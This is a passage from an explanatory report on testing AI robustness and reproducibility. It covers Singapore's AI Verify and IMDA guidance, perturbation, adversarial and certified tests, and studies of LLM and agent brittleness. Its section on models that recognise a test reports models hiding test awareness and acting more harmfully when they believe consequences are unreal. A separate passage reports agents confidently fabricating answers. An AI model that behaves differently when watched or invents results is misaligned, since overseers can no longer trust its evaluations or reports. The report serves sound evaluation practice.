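Under item 3.12, companies that use somebody else's model check the vendor's accuracy claim against a test set they put together themselves. The firm can do this with the language model it rents, and the council with the assistant it buys. Both have good reason to, because a supplier's high score on general exam questions is weak evidence of accuracy on questions about housing benefit.

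Under item 6.1, the company compares accuracy with and without noise. For a model like the lender's classifier, it measures accuracy on test data, adds noise to the data and measures it again. For generative AI, it alters the prompts of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with typos, synonyms, different punctuation or adversarial changes, and scores the answers with the same metric. The assistant's spelling test is an example. AI Verify sets no maximum for the difference between the two scores.

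Under item 6.5, the company sets up a way to decide when a system has changed enough to need a new robustness review, based on changes in code, input data and output data. When the supplier updates the assistant's language model, the company's code and input data stay the same, so the company will notice the change only if it is monitoring the outputs.

Item 6.7 deals with monitoring after launch. The evidence can include alerts to administrators when the system crosses a threshold, and a pause in service if pausing is safe. AI Verify adds that the company should flag decisions made while the system was below the threshold, re-evaluate them and possibly offer redress if they did harm. This provision is unusually useful because people tend to repair a faulty system and forget about the people it has already misled. Suppose an update on 1 May makes the answers about disability benefits worse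 and the firm finds out on 20 May. The council should then contact the residents who asked about those benefits between those dates. It can do so only if it kept the conversations, which item 3.4 covers, and can identify the residents, which it can't do if the chats were anonymous.

These items differ in how much they demand as proof:

| Item | Evidence | Is a written procedure enough? |
|---|---|---|
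| 3.6 Repeated outputs | Record of a test | No |
| 3.12 Vendor's accuracy claim | Record of a test | No |
| 6.1 Accuracy with and without noise | Values from a testing tool | No |
| 6.5 Review after changes | Description of the review mechanism, such as a procedure manual | Yes |
| 6.7 Monitoring after launch | Records of monitoring and periodic validation | No |

AI Verify has 22 processes under reproducibility and robustness. Only item 6.1 uses values from a technical tool as its evidence. Eleven others call for "internal documentation of physical testing", and the other ten call for documents or logs alone. The "physical testing" label is too broad, since it includes version control of source code, which does not measure anything.

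A document can show that a procedure exists, but not that anyone follows it. For item 6.5, an auditor could ask for the last three reviews that the mechanism triggered. If the supplier has updated the model four times and has no reviews, it is probably not following the procedure.

Even when an item requires a measurement, "Yes" means only that the company completed the process. A company whose assistant loses 30 points because of spelling mistakes can truthfully answer "Yes" to item 6.1. Anyone reading a completed checklist therefore also needs the test results.

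NIST's items on validity, safety metrics and documented testing come under the heading "Measure". They describe outcomes but don't have AI Verify's separate columns for process and evidence, so a company must work out more itself. Under one of them, regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. AI Verify's robustness and reproducibility items don't include this.

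### Choosing the threshold

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more detailed advice on thresholds. Its voluntary guidelines cover applications built on large language models (LLMs), mainly at the stage just before launch. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical chatbot and a poetry app can't sensibly share one. Each organisation sets its own threshold, and should do so before testing so that nobody changes it to suit the results.

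IMDA distinguishes hard gates from comparative thresholds. A hard gate applies where even rare failures are unacceptable because the harm is severe or irreversible, or where a regulation sets a specific figure. The assistant's rule on appeal deadlines is a hard gate, since a resident who misses a deadline may lose the right to appeal. Where there is no obvious absolute limit, the organisation can set a comparative threshold using human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. If none of these is available, it can run a small sample test and base the threshold on the results.

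Litmus is a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers from a chatbot. The default threshold is 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. A single failure on a high-stakes subject calls for investigation, whatever the overall score.

IMDA also lets organisations change a threshold after testing. They may tighten it if the remaining failures look unacceptable, since an application with 99% accuracy may fail dangerously in the other 1%. They may relax it if the failures have little impact or other safeguards catch them. Any change needs evidence and documentation, and nobody should change a threshold "quietly" to get a pass. Allowing teams to relax a threshold is still risky, because a team that has just missed its target can nearly always argue that the failures were minor. Somebody outside the team should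 therefore approve the change.

A threshold also has to suit the size of the test. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so the assistant's 200 questions are at the top of the range. Suppose the assistant gets 184 of them right as originally written and 180 when misspelt, because the misspellings turn eight correct verdicts wrong and four wrong verdicts correct. The drop is two points, so the assistant passes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a drop of about five. If the same pattern continued, the firm would need roughly 2,300 questions to rule out a drop of more than three points. Adding typos to that many questions is easy, but benefits officers would have to write a correct verdict for each one. The council could reasonably accept the smaller test if the record includes the interval along with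 the pass.

The hard gate has the same problem. An assistant that gives a wrong date 14% of the time would still answer 20 independent deadline questions without an error about 5% of the time.

IMDA's figure for rare failures is too low. It states that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, a figure it takes from the report on an earlier testing pilot. If each prompt independently has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ prompts is

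$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this comes to about 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. A company that relied on the published figure would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the failure.

### Repeated runs and repeated tests

For IMDA, consistency mainly means that an evaluation gives stable results when it is run several times under similar conditions. Testers report the variance between runs and a confidence interval around the average, and also look at the best and worst runs. If the results vary a lot, IMDA suggests refining the instructions or lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is.

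This differs from AI Verify's item 3.6, which is about individual outputs. An assistant that gets a different 20 of its 200 questions wrong in every run scores a steady 90%, but its verdicts keep changing. The firm needs to check both the score, which matters to the council, and the verdicts, which matter to the resident.

Organisations that cannot afford to repeat a whole test may run it once and then repeat a targeted subset, such as the prompts that produced borderline unsafe answers. This saves money but can miss intermittent failures. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, it will probably answer correctly in the single full run, so testers won't include that question in the repeats.

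IMDA regards a test before launch as a snapshot and gives three occasions for testing again. In scheduled reviews, a small part of the original test set is enough, and the reviews should be more frequent where information goes out of date quickly. When user feedback raises subjects that the tests missed, the organisation updates the test set. After a significant change, it repeats the original tests. IMDA's examples of such changes include a new language model and new system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives with every question). These examples cover the supplier's update that item 6.5 could miss, but the firm still has to find out about the update before it can retest.

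### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport's customer chatbot, a bank's email generator and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. An outside party had to run every test, and each test had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying model.

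The hardest part was finding test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairs reported difficulty finding or creating realistic questions that also covered unusual cases and attacks. Public benchmarks were little help except for general risks such as toxic content. Most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases, and many projects took a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. This is manageable for a small firm, though the benefits officers would spend most of their time on it writing questions.

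Only three pairs reported difficulty getting repeatable test results. That may understate the problem, because a tester who runs each case once cannot tell whether the results repeat.

The hospital's tool shows why testers have to state the claim before choosing the metric. A standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally, but a colonoscopy summary that omits the number of polyps can be useless even if the rest is complete. Medical staff therefore had to identify the essential facts before the score could be meaningful. The testing firm, Softserve, also compared the facts the tool extracted with a specialist's list and checked the tool's recommendation against the decision tree in the medical guideline. Ordinary scripts can do both comparisons, so these results did not depend on another language model's judgement.

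The participants used the word "robustness" for different properties, so a buyer who reads "tested for robustness" in two reports cannot assume it means the same thing in both. Standard Chartered, a bank, measured the similarity between email drafts that its application generated from the same inputs, which is closer to repeatability. The testing firm Resaro introduced missing values, numerical errors and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant, which is much closer to item 6.1.

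The organisers did not seek access to the test results. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but it means the pilot provides evidence on how firms design tests, not on how strict their thresholds were or how many applications would have failed.

### Forty-four requirements for an audit

An audit goes further than a test because the auditor judges whether all the evidence, including test results, logs and documents, supports the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. The requirements range from stating the scope of the claim to logging enough detail to diagnose a failure.

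The practitioners chose "agree" or "strongly agree" in about 81% of their ratings of the requirements, and every requirement had at least 71% agreement. Support was strongest for making audit tools compatible with the system's infrastructure (88%), checking the quality of the test data (87.5%) and documenting risks, evidence and conclusions (87%). It was weakest for deciding whom to consult according to their exposure to robustness failures (72%) and for using training methods that improve robustness (73%).

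Respondents disagreed more in their written comments than in their ratings. They wanted common metrics and terms but objected to compulsory tools and methods. Standardised metrics drew the most disagreement of any requirement, at 11%, although 83% supported them. Some doubted that an organisation needs automated release pipelines to be audited properly, and one considered dashboards optional. Others warned against overburdening low-risk systems or repeating an assessment after every minor change. One complained that the requirements confused auditing with engineering, and said an auditor should check whether a fix works, not prescribe it.

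Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. Under it, the auditor should identify the external models, data and services that a system depends on, assess how a failure or change in them would affect the system, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This may be the most important requirement for the benefits assistant, but the survey had already ended, so no one has rated it.

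The ratings are weak evidence that the list is good. Respondents can easily agree that an audit should document its findings, and a survey in which large majorities support every item does little to separate essential requirements from desirable ones. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in such an audit or assessment. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They also say that nobody has yet used the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they improve audits or lead two auditors to the same conclusion. The list gives no thresholds and is best used to spot omissions in an audit plan.

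### Owners who set their own limits

Critics of Article 15 object that providers can set arbitrary limits and comply superficially. The same objection applies to AI Verify and IMDA's guidelines. If spelling mistakes lower an assistant's score by nine points, its provider can set the limit at ten and still pass.

Acceptable limits depend on context, so different systems need different limits. This is the usual defence of letting a system's owner choose them, but it does not show that the owner should, since a regulator could set limits for each field or a customer could set them in a contract.

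IMDA's comparative thresholds are a better answer because they base the limit on something the owner does not control. If benefits officers answer misspelt emails as accurately as correctly spelt ones, a ten-point drop in the assistant's accuracy is hard to defend. Comparison with the previous version is less reliable, because an assistant that loses two points with each update stays within a three-point limit every time but is ten points worse after five updates. The firm should also compare each new version with the one the council originally approved.

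Outside testers make the measurement more trustworthy because they have less reason than the developers to pick easy questions and may know of failures the developers have not considered. But they usually work to the client's brief. In the pilot, the deployers decided which risks mattered most, and some of them found their own testers. An outsider can accurately report a nine-point drop, and the system will still pass if the limit is ten. The practitioners Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed were less supportive of independent review than of most other requirements, with 76% agreeing with it and 20% neutral.

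Testers also vary in quality, and participants in the pilot asked for a way to accredit them. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme in May 2026. The country's economic development agency said the scheme would start by the third quarter of the year and be the first in Asia (EDB, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, which runs the scheme, said companies struggle to find capable testers because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said the scheme was meant to set standards and give people confidence in the testers themselves (GovInsider, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, 2026).

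AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes accredited firms as having the technical competence and operational readiness to evaluate AI systems against a defined scope. Accreditation should keep out incompetent testers, but it does not set how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and accredited firms still depend on clients for their income. The scheme might lead to shared expectations about reasonable limits over time, since the foundation also wants it to establish what good testing looks like.

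The replies make the measurement more trustworthy, but the objection still applies to the limit. The most practical remedy is to have someone who doesn't profit from a pass set the limit, and to publish it next to the result. The council could write the three-point limit into its contract with the firm. But the council has its own reasons to be lenient, since the assistant saves staff time. It should therefore also publish the limit and the measured drop on its website, where welfare advisers who deal with the assistant's mistakes can challenge them.

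## Testing whether performance holds when inputs change

A rule that accuracy may fall by at most three percentage points means little until someone chooses the test inputs, because a system can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Testers can alter ordinary inputs at random, collect data from another place or period, search for the alteration that lowers accuracy the most, or prove mathematically that no alteration below a certain size changes the output.

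The EU AI Act does not specify which robustness tests to run. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the robustness requirements in Article 15 to seven methods, including stress tests, deliberate fault injection and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. The list helps with planning, but it gives no pass marks and leaves out mathematical proofs.

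### Random and natural perturbations

The tester takes cases with known correct answers, alters a copy of each, and runs the system on both versions. On a loan form the alteration might be a missing field or a rounding error. In a question to the benefits assistant it might be a typo or a paraphrase. Computer-vision researchers made such tests popular in the late 2010s by adding blur, noise and fog to standard photographs at several strengths. The main result is the performance drop,

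$$\text{Drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{perturbed}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct answers or another performance measure.

Suppose the lender takes 2,000 past applications with known outcomes and adds small errors like those sometimes found in its credit-history feed. The figures are invented.

| | Correct on altered form | Wrong on altered form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean form | 1,710 | 110 | 1,820 |
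| Wrong on clean form | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 1,750 | 250 | 2,000 |

The classifier loses 110 cases and gains 40, so the drop is 70 cases in 2,000, or 3.5 percentage points. Each application appears in both conditions, which makes this a paired comparison, and the uncertainty comes from the 150 cases whose result changed. With $b$ cases lost and $c$ gained out of $n$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{2000}\sqrt{150-2.45} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

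The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop, from about 2.3 to 4.7 points. The lender's three-point tolerance lies inside it, so the test shows neither that the lender met the tolerance nor that it broke it. The lender should therefore decide before the test whether it has to show that it met the tolerance or a regulator has to show that it didn't. For a system that refuses people loans, the burden of proof should probably fall on the lender. More data would also help, but if the same pattern continued, the lender would need about 11,300 applications to tell a drop of 3.5 points from one of 3.

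An average can also hide a much larger drop in accuracy for one group. Suppose 200 of the applicants are self-employed, and they account for 50 of the lost cases and none of the gained ones. Accuracy falls by 25 points for them and by about one point for everyone else.

Averaging over different strengths of perturbation raises a similar problem. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) calculates how much performance drops when AI agents that call software tools encounter faults. For each family of faults, it averages the success rate over light, medium and heavy versions, giving each equal weight, although light faults are presumably much more common in use.

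The test is invalid if the alteration changes the correct answer. Deleting the words "I'm a student" from a question about housing benefit may change the verdict, in which case the assistant should answer differently. Somebody has to check the altered questions, which is slow. Tamponi and colleagues list an alternative called metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs respond to a meaningful change in the input. For example, the lender could check that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. It can run this check on new applications because it doesn't need to know who repaid.

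### Data from another place or period

A shift test uses real cases from a setting that was not in the model's training data, such as another hospital, a later year or a new sales channel. Nobody has to invent the changes, so the test can expose problems that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the lender wants to start buying applications from a price-comparison site. Its classifier is right on 1,820 of 2,000 applications from its own website and on 1,750 of 2,000 from the comparison site. The drop is again 3.5 points, but the two sets contain different people, so the lender can't pair the results, and the 95% interval widens to between 1.6 and 5.4 points.

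The cause of the drop is also less clear than in a perturbation test, because applicants from the comparison site may be harder for any classifier to predict. The lender could check this by training a second classifier on data from that site. If it does no better than the original on new applicants from there, adapting to the site is unlikely to recover the lost accuracy. Accuracy can also rise if fewer people default in the new setting. A classifier that approves nearly everybody will then be more accurate, even though it is no better at identifying who will default.

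Sometimes data from a new place also uses labels that mean something different. In the tuberculosis study that Tamponi and colleagues describe, the Chinese X-rays came from confirmed cases, while the American ones showed features associated with tuberculosis and included other lung abnormalities. The study measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A fall in AUROC could come from the new population, the different labels or both.

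Tests on later periods are slow because the lender must wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid. They also cover only the applicants it approved, since it has no repayment records for the others.

### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial test starts from a perturbation set $S(x)$, which contains every altered version of the input $x$ that the tester allows. The tester then looks for any version that makes the system fail. Worst-case accuracy is

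$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i],$$

where $f(x')$ is the system's output and $y_i$ the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so a case counts as correct only if the system gets every version right.

If the set is small, the tester can try everything in it and find the exact worst-case accuracy for that set. The lender might allow three ways of rounding the income, two orders for the names on a joint application and five ways of writing the same job title. That makes 30 versions of each application, or 60,000 scores for 2,000 applications, which an ordinary computer can produce quickly.

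Photographs and long texts have too many possible versions to try them all, so the tester has to search for ones that cause mistakes. A tester with access to the model's internals can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each input number would affect the model's error. The tester moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings it back if it has left the permitted set, and repeats. Without such access, the tester sends many queries and keeps the changes that bring the system closer to a mistake. The kidney-cancer study in Tamponi and colleagues' comparison used six attacks, covering both kinds, at three strengths each. It reported AUROC before and after the attacks, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

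When an attack fails to find inputs that break a system, a stronger attack might still find them, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues point out that when developers use poor-quality data to train a model to resist attacks, testing it with weaker attacks can make it look more robust than it is. A report that a system "withstood adversarial testing" is hard to interpret unless it lists the attacks and the number of attempts.

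### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change within a given set will alter the output. The ISO/IEC technical report on neural networks calls the techniques behind such proofs formal methods, and Tamponi and colleagues note that these methods rely on restrictive assumptions. Randomized smoothing is one technique that works even for large models because it needs only the model's outputs.

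To apply randomized smoothing to a loan application, the lender would first rescale every numerical field so that one unit equals one standard deviation among applicants. It would then make many copies of the application and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy. The original classifier decides on each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent decision.

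Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent decision and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the next one. The smoothed decision then cannot change as long as the total change to the form, measured as straight-line (Euclidean) distance, is smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With only two decisions, approve and refuse, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The formula holds because moving the form by a distance $d$ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading decision from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$.

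Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the classifier approves 920 of 1,000 noisy copies. The lender can be 95% confident that the true probability of approval is at least 0.90. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is about 1.28, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. If one standard deviation of monthly income is €1,000, an error of up to €320 in the income figure alone cannot turn the approval into a refusal. If ten fields are all wrong by the same amount, the guarantee covers an error of only about a tenth of a standard deviation in each, because the radius limits the combined distance.

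The lender can repeat this for all its test cases and calculate the share that are correct and have a radius of at least, say, 0.3. This is the certified accuracy, a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit for the same smoothed classifier and the same set of changes. If certified accuracy is 70% and the best attack leaves 81% of cases correct, worst-case accuracy is between 70% and 81%. Because $p_A$ is estimated from a random sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

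The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the lender would also have to score each application a thousand times once the system is in service. It also covers only small numerical changes. Removing a credit history is not a small numerical change, and a spelling mistake is not obviously one either. For text, Tamponi and colleagues cite work that defines a safe radius by word substitutions. That could cover a resident who writes "flat" instead of "apartment", but probably not one who rearranges the whole question.

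### How much rewording and formatting change the results

Current language models still lose accuracy when testers make superficial changes to a question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of perturbations to existing benchmarks. The first altered words, for example with typos and extra spaces. The second, padding, put characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. The third added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth paraphrased the question. A language model and three expert annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

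The figures below are drops in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, Romanou and colleagues counted only the perturbation in each group that lowered the score most.

| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
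| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. Even so, altering words lowered the score of every model in the study by more than six points. That is a problem for the benefits assistant, whose users mostly make spelling mistakes. The perturbations also affected some models more than others, and a single one changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases. A firm that picks its language model from a leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one for misspelt questions.

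Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and gave them to eight open-weight models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. The gap between these last two measures, averaged over all models and benchmarks, was 74.7 percentage points.

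Much of the difference between the studies arises because Romanou and colleagues choose the single worst perturbation for a whole benchmark, while Thakur and colleagues choose the worst wording separately for each problem. The second measure falls as testers add wordings. If each of 20 rewordings independently broke 4.4% of Phi-4's correct answers, Phi-4 would still solve about 89% of the problems under any one rewording but only about 38% under all 20. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of rewordings, which Thakur and colleagues report inconsistently. They give an average of 20.2 per problem when they describe the experiment and "roughly 13" when they discuss how many a tester needs.

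Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. In one original problem, one book is 5 mm thinner than another, but in the printed part of the rewording, that difference is what has to be found. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which was correct if the full rewording left out the 5 mm. Language models did all the checking and scoring, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check these judgements against human ones. Their experiment is good evidence that wording affects performance, but the 74.7-point figure is probably too high.

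They also find that strong models lose more answers from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points but can lose 95. Testing a single rewording found only 30% of the problems whose result changed under the full set of rewordings, while testing ten found 93%. A tester therefore needs several versions of each prompt, which the IMDA starter kit's advice on how many prompts to use does not cover.

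Some apparent errors come from the scoring software. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five prompt formats and collected 140,000 answers. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the script could read the answer. A reply of "the answer is probably B" may be correct and still score zero if the script expects a single letter. The council has people reading the replies, so this would be a fault in the test, but it would be a real failure if another program had to read the assistant's verdict.

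### Agents with bad information or broken tools

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as reading files or searching a database, and each result affects what it does next. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks that combine several software applications. The study created 12 altered versions of each task by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the material carried over from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools.

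Every model did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues mostly report the relative loss, which is the drop divided by the clean score. This can reverse which of two drops looks larger. Claude Opus 5 lost 12.8 points on APEX-Agents, or 15.8% of its clean score. Hunyuan-3-High lost only 7.7 points on Toolathlon, but that was 48.1% of its clean score. A contract that allows "a 3% drop" should state whether the drop is measured in points or as a percentage of the clean score.

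The figures for individual models are rough because each model attempted each version once and one Toolathlon task is worth four points of the clean score, so the general pattern is more reliable than the ranking. More capable models tended to lose less, but not always. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, although the two differ by one point on an index of general capability.

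Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had completed in the clean version. In 27 of the runs, the agent never noted that anything might be wrong, and it did not identify the altered input as a possible problem in any of the 30. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer.

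Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced nine kinds of tool fault. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents gave a correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong one in 6% to 26%. One agent read a sales file that had lost half its rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

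The type of fault made a large difference. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error message, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the agent was denied access to a file, 15% did, and in 78% of runs the agent gave no result or admitted that it couldn't get one. The 38% figure may be too low, because the incomplete-data fault left the data unchanged in more than a quarter of the runs where it occurred.

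The ordinary performance drop counts a wrong answer and "I can't check that right now" as the same loss. The difference matters to the council because a resident who gets the second reply will telephone the benefits office, while one who gets a wrong answer may not apply at all. The firm should therefore report wrong answers and refusals separately, and include a test in which the store of benefit rules returns only half a page.

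### Why one pass says little about the next

Llama3.1-8b would pass a paraphrase test with no measurable loss, then lose more than 20 points when quotation marks and line breaks were changed. The two changes affect the model differently, so there is little reason to expect the results to agree. Combinations are also hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues ran seven models on 15,456 instances with a single kind of fault, then mixed the kinds. The difference between the success rate on a mixture and the rate on the harder of its two faults alone did not follow a simple pattern. Romanou and colleagues found drops of up to about 45% when they applied two perturbations in turn to a small model, and the result depended on the order.

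Likewise, passing one of the four kinds of test does not show that a system would pass another. A certificate of robustness to small errors in income does not cover applicants from another country, and good results in another country do not show how the system performs when someone manipulates their answers on the form.

Whoever chooses the perturbations has a lot of control over the result. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, adding blank space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. A firm that wanted its assistant to pass could have a language model paraphrase the questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may even make questions easier, because they standardise the language. There is also no universal list of hard perturbations that would prevent a firm from choosing easy ones. In Xu and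 colleagues' study, altered procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did the most on Toolathlon.

The best source of perturbations is usually the system's own records. The council could take 500 misspelt questions from last year's conversations and have somebody correct the spelling, which produces pairs with real mistakes in realistic proportions. Testing on these pairs would give a fair estimate of average performance in ordinary use, but it would not show what an attacker could do, so the firm would still need to search for the worst input on subjects where a wrong answer does serious harm. Both sides should agree on the list of perturbations before testing and record any they considered but left out.

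### What robustness costs

Making a system more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the lender's classifier uses the monthly spending that applicants report, which predicts default well but is easy to understate. With that field, the classifier is right on a hypothetical 91% of honest forms and 80% of manipulated ones. Without it, the classifier is right on 88% of both. If a share $q$ of applicants understate their spending, overall accuracy with the field is $91 - 11q$ percent. This falls below 88% when $q$ exceeds $3/11$, so dropping the field improves accuracy if more than about 27% of applicants do so. In practice, that share would probably grow as applicants learned that understating their spending helped them.

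A model's design affects how severe the trade-off is. Tamponi and colleagues report that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a neural network during training, improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. Randomized smoothing also involves a trade-off, because the noise that protects against small errors hides real differences between applicants. More noise can also shrink the radius. If the lender doubled $\sigma$ to 0.5 and the bound on approvals fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the radius would fall from 0.32 to 0.26.

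A badly designed safeguard can reject good answers. Kaynar and colleagues first used a second language model to veto answers that looked fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 stopped wrong answers and 39 stopped correct ones. They then replaced most of that judgement with ordinary code that compared the numbers in an answer with the data the tools had returned. Correct answers then rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Accuracy and robustness both improved, but each run needed about six extra model calls. The supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, which may explain part of the improvement.

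In Romanou and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning step by step before answering also helped on both counts, but the drop caused by altered words shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. A provider is therefore unlikely to eliminate this sensitivity just by switching to a better reasoning model.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Some language models can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models records of conversations and found that they distinguished tests from real use at rates well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it had recognized a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

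Reading a model's output is a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. A simple measurement of each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 would be guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The test prompts came from well-known benchmarks and the real ones from ordinary chats, so the measurement may partly reflect differences in style, such as whether a prompt looks like a school mathematics problem, rather than whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

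It is less certain whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Researchers study this by steering, or altering a model's internal activity to make it more or less aware of a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also reports that awareness of a test can change behaviour, for example by making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests when the consequences do not seem real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites a 2026 study in which adding or removing statements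 of awareness in open-weight models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

Most of this evidence concerns safety, such as harmful requests and covert actions, rather than factual accuracy. There is no obvious reason why the benefits assistant would get housing benefit wrong only when nobody is testing it. The concern is more serious for the misuse filter, if a language model runs it. It hardly applies to the lender's classifier, which only calculates a score from the fields on a form.

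Recognising a test could also distort the measured effect of spelling mistakes. If a model treats both the clean and the misspelt questions as a test, any effect of that recognition on its accuracy may cancel out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. But spelling mistakes might make a question look more like one from a real resident, so that the model no longer recognises it as a test. The drop in accuracy would then combine the effect of the mistakes with the effect of this change in recognition.

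*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test scores alone cannot show how much an assistant's performance differs between testing and use. Two assistants could both score 98% in a test, while one scores 98% with residents and the other 80%. The paper recommends claiming only what the evidence supports, which is sensible but leaves the council without an accuracy figure for real use. The firm can get closer to that figure by copying questions from real conversations and sending them through the normal website, with the same instructions and tools as any other question. Benefits officers can then grade a sample of the assistant's answers to actual residents and compare that error rate with the one for the copied questions.

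## Reproducing a past output

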